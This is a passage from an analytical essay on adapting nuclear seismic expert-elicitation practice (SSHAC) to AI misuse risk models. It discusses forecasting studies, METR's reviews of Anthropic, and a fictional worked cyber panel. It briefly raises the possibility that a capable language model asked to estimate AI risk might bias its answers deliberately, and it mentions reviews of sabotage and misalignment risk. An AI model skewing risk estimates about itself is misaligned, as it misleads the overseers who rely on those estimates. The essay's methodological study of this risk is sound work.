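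The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* was well qualified in biology, with 27 of its 46 experts reporting expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Its big mistake was about AI. The experts also forecast that safeguards could undo most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median forecast of the risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

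### A forecast checked against a laboratory trial

FRI's next study in this area is unusual because researchers measured the answer to a cross-field question. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks relevant to making viruses. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025. Before the results were in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report their median forecasts, from which the last column is calculated:

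| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest away, with the biosecurity experts' medians between those of the other two groups. The differences between groups are uncertain because there were so few forecasters, and none of Parry and colleagues' statistical tests was conclusive.

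The virologists' main mistake was to greatly overestimate what novices could do with the internet and no AI, perhaps because people who have practised a technique for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their estimate of the uplift from AI, a ratio of 1.3, was closer to the actual result than the superforecasters' ratio of 2. For a risk model that already had a good baseline and lacked only an uplift estimate, the virologists might have been the better source.

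The trial's percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so it can't rule out a small benefit or harm from the models. It is also weak evidence about newer models. But it shows that researchers can test a node even when they can't test the whole risk.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates for hypothetical future trials also covered a much narrower range than before. That could be a good sign, because they now shared solid evidence, but they had also seen one another's forecasts and may have just moved towards the group. An integrator would want to know which explanation was right, and could have found out by showing the trial results first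 and the other forecasts later.

### Sceptics, worriers and large surveys

Some years before these studies, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger argued and worked together to find out why they disagreed. It had proponents in roughly the SSHAC sense, but no integrators to listen to both sides and produce one distribution.

Without an integrator, whoever uses the forecasts has to choose how to combine them. If one side puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric mean is about 1.4%. Neither figure depends on which side had the better arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, and in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* it asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth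 of humanity.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent survey, used the Delphi method with 272 experts. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, so two experts who both answered 10% may have had very different events in mind.

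Someone should also check the combined risk that the answers imply. If each of the 18 risks independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap a good deal, so the combined chance should be lower, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 85%. A SSHAC team would calculate a combined figure and ask the experts whether they believed it. The survey is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their size.

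### Experts who know both fields

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The participants thought that meaningful estimates need people who have deep knowledge of a risk domain and also know enough about AI development. In their opinion, people with deep domain knowledge are scarce, and those who also know enough about AI development are rarer still. Several of the participants work on AI risk models, including some at SaferAI.

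Such people may not be strictly necessary, since superforecasters without specialist training made the best predictions of the success rates in the laboratory trial. But that question had a simple answer that a trial could measure. Workshop participants were unsure whether superforecasters would do as well on a highly technical question, such as how much a certain AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

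Jackson and colleagues see language models as another possible substitute, but a model would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself. Its training data would shape its answers, and a more capable model might bias them deliberately. They recommend human oversight and much more testing. They also expect knowledge of how AI works in practice to spread among domain experts, which would ease the shortage.

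Some of the workshop's other ideas resemble SSHAC practice. Participants thought an organisation should not provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them. These proposals separate organisations, while the SSHAC roles mostly separate people within one project. A project could follow all these proposals and still have nobody whose job is to weigh a security specialist's argument against a machine learning researcher's.

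The workshop also favoured several competing models over a single one. The comparison between Livermore and EPRI supports this. But several models would cost more and draw on the same few experts. If those experts advised every team, the models might agree because they shared a mistake.

Jackson and colleagues also warn about hidden connections between nodes. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Experts who know only one step cannot judge these correlations, so someone has to understand the whole chain.

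### Biology without an incident record

A panel estimating cyber risk can compare its estimates with years of reports on real break-ins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applied SaferAI's method to cyber and biological misuse, and found that it could not produce a defensible risk estimate for biological misuse. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that their rate is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how many people attempt them each year, how often a full attempt succeeds or how much harm would follow.

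The baseline is therefore hypothetical too. A cyber expert can estimate how often attackers succeed at a step, but a biosecurity expert has to estimate how likely an imaginary attacker who decided to try would be to succeed. Anterola and colleagues conclude that elicitation can make such judgments more careful and attach ranges to them, but that no one can check them against attacks that have never happened.

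In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because 30 years would pass without an event 91% of the time if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 64% of the time if it were 1.5%. Thirty years without an event therefore do little to show which of FRI's two medians is closer to the truth.

Anterola and colleagues think that a biological panel needs three kinds of knowledge:

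- Biosecurity experts can judge what a benchmark score means for real-world ability.
- Specialists in biological weapons can judge whether a threat scenario is realistic.
- People who work in biodefence know how well existing barriers hold.

None of these is a machine learning researcher, though the first group would need to know a good deal about AI. With so many specialities, it would be hard for every panellist to answer every question well, as the NRC found in its coolant leak project. This makes the case for having some people teach the others and some people integrate the answers stronger here than in cybersecurity.

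Someone must also be responsible for the structure of the model. In a model built as a chain of steps, an attacker must complete every step to succeed. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages have alternative routes, and a model with only one route will understate the risk. If three independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.27. Experts who disagree about whether the routes are real alternatives disagree about which model is right, and averaging their probabilities would not settle that.

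Researchers have published parts of what such a panel would need, but they have not yet published a study that estimates every stage of an attack against an explicit baseline and that different AI companies accept. A group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working to fill this gap, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modelling.

### Who owns the numbers

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* comes closest to having an integrator. Its single author drew on many discussions and interviews and a forecasting survey that FRI helped run, and was responsible for interpreting them. However, even a Level 1 SSHAC study needs more than one integrator.

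In the other studies, the organisers did part of an integrator's work without being called integrators. SaferAI's staff chose the scenarios, the steps, the benchmarks, the shapes of the curves and the equal weights. They published these choices and their reasons, so other people can criticise them. But the nine experts did not have to endorse the finished model, whereas every member of a SSHAC team would have to.

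Ownership also matters when people reuse the numbers. Anterola and colleagues borrowed step probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario to illustrate a cyberattack that takes over a company's whole network, although the hardest steps in the two attacks are different. Changing two of the borrowed values raised the estimated chance of success from about 0.05 to 0.12. They call the result a placeholder and kept it out of their main totals. A less careful user might include such a result in theirs, and there is no panel that could object.

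The table compares the roles in each elicitation with the SSHAC roles. "Absent" means nobody appears to have held the role, and "unclear" means published summaries do not show whether anyone did.

| Study | Resource experts | Proponents | Integrators | Process reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, human panel | Absent; organisers supplied the baseline and tasks | Absent; experts discussed their differences | Absent; equal weights for nine experts | Absent; specialists checked baseline values |
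| Murray and colleagues, language models | Absent; organisers wrote the prompts | Absent; no discussion | Absent; five personas | Absent; one expert checked the values |
| Williams and colleagues | Unclear | Unclear | Absent; medians of each group | Unclear |
| Parry and colleagues | Partly; forecasters saw the trial results before the second survey | Absent; forecasters saw one another's forecasts | Absent; medians of each group | Unclear |
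| FRI's sceptics and worriers | Unclear | Present; two opposing sides | Absent | Unclear |
| MIT | Unclear | Unclear | Absent; averages of the experts' answers | Unclear |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Partly; interviews with specialists | Unclear | Partly; one author | Unclear |

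## Conditions in AI that a seismic panel does not face

Even if an AI project filled every SSHAC role, it would face four problems that seismic teams meet in a milder form or not at all. AI systems change faster than a large panel can work. The companies that build them hold much of the evidence and employ many of the experts. Some of that evidence is too dangerous or too valuable to publish. Attackers, unlike geological faults, also respond to what defenders do. SSHAC practice suggests an answer to each problem, but nobody has tried these on an AI risk model, and some look much better than others.

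### Years of work and months of change

The Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States took 44 months, and Level 4 studies have taken three to four years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares the costs of the levels without giving figures, but workshop attendance gives a rough idea of the labour. Three workshops of three to five days, with 25 to 50 people at each, take 225 to 750 person-days, not counting the work of building the models.

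METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would grow about tenfold in a year and about 4,800-fold in 44 months. That extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but a panel that took 44 months would probably finish with an estimate for systems that hardly anyone still used.

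The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, the horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that equals only about four months of growth. For a panel that takes a year, growth during the study is therefore a bigger problem than errors in measuring today's systems.

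A longer time horizon doesn't automatically make a risk estimate wrong, though. SaferAI's estimates, for example, already allow for systems that can solve harder benchmark tasks. Such estimates go out of date when systems outgrow the hardest task, when defences change, or when experts learn that a task was a poor guide to real attacks. How long the rest of the model lasts depends on how strongly the risk responds to progress. Suppose that the yearly damage grows by a fraction *g* each time the horizon doubles, that the sponsor can accept an estimate that is too low until the damage has grown by a fraction *e*, and that the doubling time is *D*. An estimate that nobody updates then lasts for

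$$T = D\,\frac{\ln(1+e)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

If *e* is 50% and *g* is 15%, the estimate lasts about ten months. If the damage doubles whenever the horizon does, it lasts about two months. Nobody has measured *g*, but a panel could ask its experts to estimate it at the start and use the answer to decide how long the study can take.

### Lighter studies and partial updates

Seismic hazard studies go out of date too, only more slowly. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a SSHAC study as a snapshot in time, and its 2018 guidelines set out how to decide whether an old one is still good enough. The owner first commissions a Level 1 study that uses whatever data, models and methods have appeared since. The analysts then compare it with the old study on six points:

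- whether the data, models or methods have changed
- whether those changes affect the inputs to the hazard calculation
- whether the mean hazard has changed significantly, usually at yearly frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000
- whether the technical reasons behind the model have changed, even if the hazard has not
- how the new mean hazard compares with what the facility's design allows for
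- whether the resulting risk exceeds the safety target

The comparison leads to one of five outcomes. The last column of the table shows what each might look like for an AI risk model.

| Outcome | When it applies | SSHAC level | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Much of the model needs to change, or the changes matter a great deal | 3 or 4 | AI systems start to run whole attacks that the model assumed people would run |
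| Revise | A few parts need to change | 2 or 3 | New incident data change the estimate for one step |
| Refine | A regional model needs the details of one site | 2 or 3 | A company applies a shared attack model to its own system and safeguards |
| Correct | The report contains a nontechnical error | None | A table in the report has the wrong label |
| No update | The study still gives the right center, body and range | None | A new system solves a task that the panel has already considered |

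A team can limit a revision to the parts that need to change, provided that it considers how they affect the others. It can do this only if the first team wrote down its reasons. In its 2012 guidance, the NRC expected studies to last longer because later analysts could check new data against the existing model and its assumptions.

The rules leave it to experts to judge what counts as a significant change. This is a weakness for AI, because a company about to release a product has a reason to find that nothing significant has changed. A sponsor could agree beforehand on a threshold for requiring a revision, such as a 50% rise in the estimated damage.

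A shared model saves more time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes two kinds of regional study. In a phased study, a Level 3 or 4 team builds a general model for the whole region, and smaller teams later adapt it to each site, presumably at Level 2. In an integrated study, one project covers the region and several specific sites. This takes longer at first but can cost less than a series of separate Level 3 or 4 studies. With either kind, the earthquake catalogue only has to be compiled once, and a small pool of experts can cover more sites.

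The phased version suits AI better, because most of the AI systems to be assessed don't exist yet when the work begins. A large panel could spend a year on a general model of ransomware attacks, and a small team could then adapt it to each new AI system within weeks. Some seismic practitioners told the Commission that regional models need tracking and central version control. AI would need this even more, since two companies might otherwise report risks calculated from different versions of the same risk model.

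These methods answer most of the objection about time, but the Commission expects regulators to spend longer on lower-level studies of dangerous facilities, and sponsors to have to do more to defend them. A small team that works quickly is also likely to accept the structure it inherits, so if the general model omits a route of attack, each company's refinement will probably omit it too.

### Evidence that belongs to the developer

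METR has shown how quickly a small team can work. From August to October 2026, its staff worked inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is about 140 person-days, less than the lowest estimate above for attendance at three seismic workshops. Even so, time horizons would have grown by about 60% during those eleven weeks.

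METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

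The published case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may well be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have weighed it differently.

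Seismic studies also depend on interested parties. The plant owner pays for the study and controls access to the ground under the plant. But government agencies and universities record earthquakes with their own instruments and publish the data. An AI company may be the only source of information about its unreleased systems, its training methods and the ways its customers misuse its products.

A resource expert has to present evidence impartially, which is hard for someone whose salary and shares depend on how people interpret it. Under the SSHAC roles, a developer's employee could instead appear as a proponent, who is expected to take a side, and an outside evaluator who had seen the same data could serve as the resource expert.

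Such evaluators now exist. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has started to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens to use its models. METR discloses on its home page that other large AI companies have also given it access and tokens. METR therefore depends on these companies to some extent, since it could not do this kind of work if they denied it access.

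METR has still published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model was too small and poorly framed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

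Independence does not help a panel much if the developer chooses what the panel sees. Suppose a developer runs five trials of how often attackers succeed with its system, and the results scatter around a true value of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it hands over only the two lowest results, the panel will on average see a success rate of about 0.22. Both numbers are genuine, and a conflict-of-interest form would not reveal that the developer withheld the other three.

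An AI panel could specify a test in advance and pay an outside laboratory to run it, as a SSHAC study pays a specialty contractor. The panel could then receive all the results. The trial with 153 novices described earlier shows that outsiders can run such tests on systems the public can use.

Disclosure of interests, outside evaluators and commissioned tests are probably enough for assessing misuse of a released system, because testers can use the same system as criminals. They are less adequate for assessing unreleased systems or the speed of a company's research, because the panel then depends on access that the developer grants and can withdraw.

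### Review behind closed doors

Interested outsiders can watch the workshops of a Level 3 or 4 seismic study and check its calculation against the final report, so the reviewers' closure letter is never the only reason to trust the result. An AI panel could not always be this open, because a full account of where an AI system helps most in the steps of making a virus, and why, would be useful to someone who wanted to make one.

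A panel should treat evidence kept secret because it is dangerous differently from trade secrets. A regulator or court could require a company to show its trade secrets to a panel, and these lose value as competitors catch up. Evidence about a software flaw also becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaw, so a cyber panel could publish some of its material later, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer.

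Seismic practice does not seem to offer a precedent for a study whose reviewers see important evidence that the public may not. The best precedents are METR's reviews of Anthropic, and the terms of these reviews have varied. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was lighter and covered part of the August report.

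| Review | What the reviewers saw | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, on sabotage | The unredacted report and other material | The review discussed Anthropic's redactions to the public version of the report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
| METR, on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
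| METR, on the pace of research | Internal data and interviews with staff | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence; METR listed what it could and could not discuss |

The right to tell readers that something is missing, and whether the conclusions depend on it, is worth copying. Readers can then decide how much to take on trust, but they still can't check the conclusions, and so far legislators haven't been able to either. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in November 2026. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. In a seismic study, the regulator can attend the experts' debates.

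Cotra (2026) makes a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. An auditor can check a claim in private if everyone agrees on how to check it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. The objection also applies to a SSHAC review panel, which has to decide whether the team's reasons are adequate without a fixed standard for a good argument. If readers can't see the reasons, they can't tell whether the reviewers were too lenient.

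Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which some people see more than others. A SSHAC study could do this by splitting its report into public and restricted parts. The public part would contain the structure of the model, the weights, the ranges, and the participants' names and interests. The restricted part would contain the dangerous evidence and the reasoning that depends on it, and the reviewers would have access to both parts. The public part could also give the result with and without the restricted evidence. If the estimate for a node is 0.10 on public evidence and 0.25 on all the evidence, readers can see how much it depends on evidence they cannot check. For some biological nodes, even that comparison might reveal too much.

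A second team with the same access could replace some of the lost outside criticism, since a rival study exposed the error in Livermore's earthquake rates. This would be expensive, and few experts would have both the knowledge and the clearance. Restricted review may be enough for a government that can send its own specialists, but the public would have to trust the reviewers. Such a study would not meet the SSHAC standard of documentation, and its report should state this.

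### Attackers who respond

Magnitude and distance let the two seismic teams work mostly separately, but even this division can cause mistakes. The scatter in a ground-motion model usually includes differences between recording sites. If analysts then add the uncertainty about the soil and rock at the plant, they count some of the variation twice. For example, if the scatter on a logarithmic scale is 0.6 at a single site and 0.3 between sites, the total is $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.3^2}$, or 0.67. Counting the between-site scatter twice raises the total to 0.73. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore recommends including the ground's response in the same SSHAC study.

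The machine learning and security specialists on an AI panel have no shared measure equivalent to earthquake magnitude. A benchmark score comes closest, but the same score may matter a lot for one kind of attack and hardly at all for another. The score also depends on the tools people add to the system. If the machine learning researchers count those tools as part of the system's ability, and the security specialists count them again as part of the attackers' skill, the estimated uplift will be too high. This is another reason to put both groups in one integration team, which should catch most such errors.

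Adaptation is harder to deal with. Suppose criminals can enter a company's network with malware, which works 30% of the time, or with stolen passwords, which work 20% of the time. They use malware at first, but a new defence cuts its success rate to 10%. The defence prevents two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded if the criminals keep using malware, but only one-third if they switch to passwords. Defenders can adapt too, perhaps by using AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

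Jackson and colleagues point out that standard cyber risk frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. These frameworks do not account for AI systems that attack on their own, or for rapid progress that makes more flaws exploitable. Engineers' methods for reactors assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is doubtful for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

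One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading into it. This makes the links between steps explicit, and analysts can update the whole network after a new test or incident. But large networks are difficult to calculate and need many well-calibrated estimates from experts. A network can include a link from defences to attackers' choices only if someone can estimate its strength.

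A SSHAC team could include the attackers' response in its logic tree. In the example above, it might give "carry on" and "switch" weights of 0.5 each, which puts the success rate after the new defence at 0.15. The team could also ask a security specialist to act as a proponent for the attackers at the workshop on models and explain how attackers would get around each defence. This would take little effort and would probably reveal routes missing from the model.

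But the weights would mean something slightly different from those in a seismic tree. The largest earthquake a fault can produce stays the same while geologists study it, so more data should eventually favour one branch. Attackers, however, may keep their current methods this year and switch next year, perhaps because of something the panel published. If they do, last year's incidents will be a poor guide to next year's, and collecting more incident data may not narrow the range of estimates.

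The team can reduce this problem by stating which defences its estimate assumes, and by treating a change in attackers' behaviour as a reason to revise it. The team still has to predict how people will react, which seismic panels have no experience of doing. A sponsor should therefore trust a panel's estimate of the risk under present defences more than its estimate of how much a new defence would reduce that risk.

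## A worked panel for a cyber node and a biosecurity node

Suppose a sponsor wants to know how likely a small criminal group is to break into a company's network with help from an AI model of a stated ability. The panel below is fictional, as are all its numbers without a named source.

Published estimates for this kind of node can differ widely. Anterola and colleagues give two probabilities for a similar attack. The first, 0.60, comes directly from a test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on a simulated company network. The second, 0.084, comes from multiplying step probabilities borrowed from SaferAI. The borrowed steps belong to a different attack, which may explain some of the gap. The rest depends on how far test results carry over to real attacks, which is the panel's main question.

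### What the number means

The TI team starts by writing definitions:

| Term | Definition | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Up to ten people with no state support | Some experts picture amateurs and others an intelligence service |
| Target | A company with 50 to 250 employees | Some experts picture a bank |
| Attempt | Everything the group does to get into one chosen company | A group that emails 1,000 companies and enters one has succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, or in its only campaign |
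| Success | The group controls the company's main servers, whether or not anyone pays | Some experts count only attacks that earn money |
| Period | The calendar year 2027 | Some experts assume today's defences and others those of 2030 |
| AI model | Completes 60% of runs through a simulated company network, with a fixed budget and set of tools | Experts assume different tools |
| Access | The group can use the model without its safeguards | Some experts allow for the model's refusals and others do not |
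| Baseline | The same attempt without useful AI, under present defences: 0.08 | Experts measure uplift from different starting points |

The definition of success alone can change the estimated probability threefold. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, the five technical steps that experts estimated have baseline probabilities of about 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.8, and victims pay about 30% of the time. The probability of success is about 0.11 if success means completing the five steps, and about 0.03 if it also requires payment. Two experts who agree about everything that happens in an attack could therefore give different estimates because they define success differently.

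The condition on the AI model resembles a real result. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in 6 of 10 runs, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run. An earlier report on the same model gave 3 out of 10. Ten runs are too few to establish a model's long-run success rate, since 6 out of 10 is compatible with any rate from about 0.26 to 0.88. The panel therefore assumes a long-run rate of 0.6 and leaves later evaluators to determine whether a particular model has reached it. The condition has to include the budget because performance rose by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and had not levelled off, according to Anterola and colleagues.

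The baseline is hard to observe now that criminals use AI. Murray and colleagues relied mostly on records from before this was common. Newer incident reports are a poor substitute because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they rarely show whether AI or something else caused a trend. The panel's incident responders therefore start with the old records and explain how defences have changed since.

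### Who takes which role

| Role | People | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Resource experts | Two model evaluators from outside the developer, and two incident responders | Explain how the tests work and what the case records contain, including the gaps |
| Proponents of carry-over | A machine learning researcher and a penetration tester, who breaks into networks with their owners' permission | Argue that a model that succeeds in the test will succeed against companies |
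| Proponents of the opposite view | A machine learning researcher and a network defender | Argue that test scores reveal little about real attacks |
| TI team | Three people from machine learning and three from security, one of whom leads | Question everyone, build the logic tree and own the result |
| Reviewers | Five outsiders, including one who has worked on a seismic or nuclear risk study | Judge whether the team considered the full range of views and justified its choices |

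Each side of the argument has someone from each field. If all the machine learning researchers were on one side and all the security specialists on the other, the team would find it harder to tell a dispute about evidence from a difference between professions.

SaferAI's human panel discussed several arguments that the proponents could use. One argument for carry-over is that the hardest test puzzles and finding a way through an unfamiliar network both require long chains of trial and error that would take a skilled person hours. Another is that many small companies have weak defences. The arguments against carry-over are that trial and error can set off alarms, and that success inside a network may depend more on how the company has set up its defences than on the attacker's skill.

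Tests can also understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used better tools to get higher performance from some models than testers did before release. A model may fail a test at a step that someone in a criminal group could easily do instead.

### Where the test begins

At the workshop on models, a proponent of carry-over argues for a success probability of 0.60, because the AI model completes 60% of its test runs and a small company should be no harder to attack than the simulated network.

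A member of the TI team who used to investigate break-ins asks where a test run begins. The proponent does not know, so the lead passes the question to a model evaluator. The evaluator explains that every run starts with the same working route into the network, which makes the results for different models comparable. (The real test that Anterola and colleagues used also has a fixed route in.) The 0.60 is therefore the probability of finishing the attack after getting in, but the panel's definition of an attempt includes getting in.

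The team then asks the incident responders how often such groups get in. Their records suggest that the groups succeed about 60% of the time without AI, the same figure as in SaferAI's model. After more discussion, the team assumes a success rate of two-thirds with AI. Multiplying 0.60 by two-thirds gives 0.40, and the proponent agrees to defend that figure instead.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises leads to ask experts for their unstated assumptions. Asking the proponent would probably have failed here, because the proponent did not know that the figure depended on having a way in. Someone who knew that getting in is often difficult asked about it, and someone who knew how the test worked answered.

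The lead also makes sure the sceptics face questions. A sceptical proponent cites recent cases in which criminals with AI did little better than criminals without it. A machine learning researcher on the team asks which models the criminals used. All were much weaker than the one in the panel's definition, so the cases provide little evidence about that model. The sceptics' argument about alarms and defences is unaffected.

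### The logic tree

The team now has three views of how well the test result carries over once a group is inside: fully, half as well or a quarter as well. After allowing for the chance of getting in, these give success probabilities of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The team calls the views high, medium and low transfer and weights them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

The other uncertainty is about defences. The team gives a weight of 0.7 to defences staying as they are and 0.3 to an improvement that multiplies the chance of success by 0.6. The tree has six branches, shown here from the lowest probability to the highest:

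| Transfer | Defences | Weight | Success probability | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Improve | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.0054 |
| Low | Unchanged | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.0210 |
| Medium | Improve | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.0180 |
| Medium | Unchanged | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.0700 |
| High | Improve | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.0144 |
| High | Unchanged | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.0560 |
| Mean | | | | 0.1848 |

The mean is about 0.185. The median is 0.20, because the cumulative weight is 0.45 at a probability of 0.12 and 0.80 at 0.20. High transfer has 20% of the weight but contributes 38% of the mean.

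To calculate uplift, the team has to adjust the baseline too, because better defences would presumably also stop some attackers who have no AI. If they lower the baseline by the same proportion, its average is 0.08 × 0.88, or about 0.07, and the AI model multiplies the chance of success by 2.6. Dividing 0.185 by the unadjusted baseline gives only 2.3.

The tree treats transfer and defences as independent. This is doubtful, because companies would have more reason to improve their defences if AI-assisted attacks often succeeded. Suppose the chance that defences improve is 0.1 with low transfer, 0.3 with medium and 0.6 with high. The overall chance is still 0.3, and the mean falls only from 0.185 to 0.178. The team can therefore record the problem and spend its time on transfer, which matters more.

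Leaving out the defence branch would raise the mean to 0.21. Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their initial models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also left them out, but checked how much the omission might matter. Their main estimate of yearly harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks fell from $68 billion to $31 billion when they assumed defensive AI would prevent three-quarters of the harm from less skilled attackers.

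The reviewers should also ask why the tree has no branch above full carry-over. If people in the group can help the model when it gets stuck, real attacks could succeed more often than test runs. If 80% of attacks succeeded after entry instead of 60%, the probability would be 0.53, higher than any branch in the current tree. The team can add a higher branch or explain why it left one out.

### Leaving out the high branch

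Some members of the TI team think high transfer is not credible and want to exclude it. Dividing the remaining weights by 0.8 raises the weight on low transfer to 0.375 and the weight on medium transfer to 0.625, and the mean falls to about 0.143. The median falls further, from 0.20 to 0.12, because in a tree this small it can only move from one branch's value to another's. If there are 1,000 attempts a year and each successful one causes a loss of $1 million, excluding high transfer lowers the expected damage by about $42 million a year.

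The team would have to justify this in writing. The Commission lists questions that regulators have found useful when they review a study, including whether independent information supports the models, whether people openly discussed what to leave out, and whether the reasons are strong enough. For this branch, the record should contain:

- the best case for high transfer, in words that its proponents accept as accurate
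- the evidence against it, and why that evidence would probably have been different if transfer were high
- a check that the team has judged the low branch by the same standard
- the mean and median with and without the branch
- the objections of any team member or proponent who disagreed
- the new evidence that would make the team restore the branch

The second item is the hardest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that a failed attempt to bring out a dangerous ability is evidence against that ability only if the attempt would have been more likely to succeed if the ability were present. An attempt that would nearly always fail, whichever view is right, cannot help the team choose between the views.

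Suppose the team commissions a trial in which testers with the AI model attack 20 companies that have agreed to take part. They succeed twice. If the three transfer values apply to these companies, the likelihood of that result with success probability *p* is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^{18}$. Multiplying each likelihood by the branch's weight, and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, gives:

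| Transfer | Weight before the trial | Weight after two successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.004 |

That would be a good reason to exclude the high branch. But the trial also moves weight from medium to low, which simple rescaling does not do, so the mean should be about 0.13 rather than 0.143.

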